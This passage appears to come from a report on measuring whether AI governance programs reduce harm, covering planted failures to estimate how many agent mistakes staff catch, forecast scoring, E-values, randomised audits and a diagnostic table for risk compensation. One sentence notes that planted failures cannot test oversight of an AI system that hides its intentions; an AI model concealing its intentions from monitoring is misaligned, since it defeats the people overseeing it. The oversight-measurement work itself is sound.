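Near misses can move in the opposite direction from harm. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the chance that a system fails from the chance that a failure causes harm at a given level of automation. For example, the retailer's agent might fail 100 times per million actions, with employees catching 90 failures in time. If a safeguard halved the failures to 50 but managers then supervised the agent less, employees might catch only 35. Near misses would fall by 61%, while harmful mistakes would rise from 10 to 15. The retailer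 should therefore record all failures and how many of them people caught.

A company can measure detection directly by planting failures. Before the governance program starts, it could insert 200 incorrect refunds and cancel each one before any money leaves. If employees report 40 of them, they are catching about 20%, so 20 reports of real mistakes imply about 100 such mistakes. If employees later report 120 of another 200 planted refunds, along with 60 real mistakes, the estimate is again about 100. With only 200 planted refunds, the detection rate in the second test could plausibly be from 53% to 67%, which puts the estimate between about 90 and 113. Chance variation in the number of real mistakes reported makes the actual uncertainty wider.

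Planted failures accurately measure how often employees notice real ones only if both are equally hard to notice. Employees may learn to recognise the planted failures or become more alert because they expect a test. Testers can also plant only the types of failure they can imagine, so this method works much better for refund errors than for an AI system that hides its intentions.

Customer complaints are another way to check how many mistakes employees miss. If employees find 60 mistakes, customers find 30, and 18 are on both lists, then employees found 60% of the mistakes that customers noticed. If they found the same share of all mistakes, the total is about 100. This estimate assumes that the two groups notice mistakes independently, but large mistakes are easier for both to notice, so the true total is probably higher. Such checks are still needed when monitoring is automated. In a study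 of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

### How to measure perceived risk

Managers who call an agent "low risk" may have different numbers in mind. A company can measure perceived risk more precisely by asking staff to forecast incidents before a program begins and again afterwards. The question should hold exposure constant, for example by asking for the chance of a serious mistake in the agent's next 10,000 actions at its present level of access. Otherwise, managers who plan to double the workload may forecast more incidents even if they believe each action has become safer.

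Suppose 100 teams make such forecasts. Before the program, every team puts its chance of a serious mistake at 40%, and 30 teams have one. Afterwards, every team puts the chance at 10%, and 20 have one. Actual risk has fallen by a third and perceived risk by three quarters. The difference is false assurance if the program caused the extra confidence.

A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the average of

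(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. In this example the score improves from 0.22 to 0.17, even though the teams have gone from overestimating the risk by 10 percentage points to underestimating it by 10. Events that happen less often are easier to score well on. The company should therefore also compare the average forecast with how often mistakes occurred, since an overall score can hide the change that matters most here.

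If employees miss most mistakes, reported incidents are a poor standard for scoring forecasts, so the company should first adjust the incident count for the share of mistakes that employees catch. It should also not show individual forecasts to the people who approve deployments, because a manager who wants more access for an agent has a reason to forecast few problems.

Forecasts measure what people believe, but a company also needs to know how they act on those beliefs. Each month, the retailer could record which customer data the agent can open, the largest refund it can issue alone, how many actions it takes and what share of them an employee checks. The retailer should also record requests for more access that the board refused. If requests double after an audit but the board rejects them all, the managers have become bolder even though exposure hasn't changed. Timing also matters, because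 if managers expanded the agent's access months before their forecasts became more optimistic, the optimism can't have caused the expansion.

### Designs that can identify the cause

Even perfect measurements don't show what would have happened without the program. In the worked case, use doubled and the number of mistakes stayed at 100. If the review board caused the doubling, the added use canceled the board's entire safety benefit, an offset of 100%. If customers would have sent twice as many complaints anyway, there would have been 200 mistakes without the board, and it prevented half of them.

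A comparison of companies with and without governance can easily confuse the program's effect with differences between the companies. One test is the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden difference would have to be to explain a result entirely. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the executive surveys, companies with better governance reported 30% fewer AI failures or risks. That is a ratio of 1/0.7, or 1.43, which gives an E-value of 2.2. Cautious management could therefore explain the whole result if it made both good governance and an absence of failures about 2.2 times as likely. A hidden difference of that size is quite plausible.

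Randomised audits avoid this problem. A large company could choose at random which of its AI systems to audit this year, as researchers did with factories in Gujarat and regulators did with workplaces in California. It would need enough systems to detect an effect. It would also need to measure incidents independently and in the same way in both groups, because auditors find problems that would otherwise go unnoticed. Systems that share a model or a team should be in the same group, or improvements will spread to the unaudited systems.

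A company could separate the effect of safeguards from the effect of reassurance by randomising when managers learn that their system has passed an audit. Auditors would examine every system and have urgent faults repaired, but the company would tell a random half of the managers whose systems passed immediately and the rest three months later. Both groups would have the same safeguards, so any difference in the access they grant during those months would come from the reassurance. The company would have to report failures without delay, and the managers could not share their results with each other.

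If every department must eventually join a program, the company can stagger the start dates. Suppose the incident rate falls from 10 to 6 per million actions in the departments that start first, and from 10 to 9 in those still waiting. The fall of 1 in the waiting departments is probably due to better models or more experience, so the program accounts for a fall of 3, not 4. A random order is best, because the comparison will overstate the program's effect if the most careful departments volunteer to go first. Managers may also rush out risky systems before their start date, which would distort the baseline, so the company needs several months of data from before anyone joins.

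Legal thresholds can produce a similar comparison. If a law applied only to companies with at least 250 employees, researchers could compare companies just above the threshold with those just below it, which should otherwise be much alike. This works only if there are many companies near the threshold and they haven't changed their size to avoid the law. SB 53 covers only a handful of developers, so researchers can't study it this way.

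The delay in the EU AI Act's high-risk duties gives researchers about a year to collect baseline data. They could then compare changes in high-risk systems after December 2027 with changes in similar systems that the duties don't cover. This comparison requires that the two groups followed similar trends beforehand, and companies that prepare early will make the effect look smaller. Because mandatory incident reporting starts at the same time as many of the safety duties, researchers also need a measure that doesn't depend on those reports, such as insurance claims, customer complaints or planted failures.

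### Diagnosing the results

Mengesha and colleagues classify risks by trends in exposure and in harm per unit of exposure. They call a risk "mitigating" when exposure rises and the harm rate falls, and take this as a sign that safeguards are working. The same pattern could be risk compensation, so a company also needs to know whether perceived risk fell and whether the program caused the extra use. If a program reduces the incident rate by a share d and causes exposure to grow to g times its old level, with severity unchanged, then

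offset = (1 − d) × (g − 1) ÷ d

When the incident rate per use halves, 20% more use offsets 20% of the expected drop in total incidents, and doubling use offsets all of it. When the rate falls by only 10%, 20% more use offsets 180% of the expected drop, so total incidents rise by 8%. A modest increase in use can therefore outweigh the benefit of a weak safeguard.

The diagnoses below assume that the company has corrected its incident rate for detection and compared all three trends with what would have happened without the program.

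| Incident rate | Perceived risk | Exposure | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Unchanged | A real safety gain, with no sign of compensation through greater use |
| Falls | Falls | Rises | Risk compensation; calculate the offset to see whether total harm fell |
| Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged | A real gain that staff haven't noticed; use may grow once they do |
| Falls | Unchanged | Rises | More use for another reason, such as a more useful product or an approval that removed a delay |
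| Unchanged | Falls | Unchanged | False assurance that nobody has acted on, perhaps because access limits are holding |
| Unchanged | Falls | Rises | False assurance that is increasing total harm; restore the earlier limits |
| Rises | Falls | Unchanged | Possible compensation through less careful checking or riskier tasks |
| Unchanged | Rises | Falls | The program revealed a danger, and people responded by using the system less |
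| Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Symbolic compliance, or a program too weak or too recent to have an effect |
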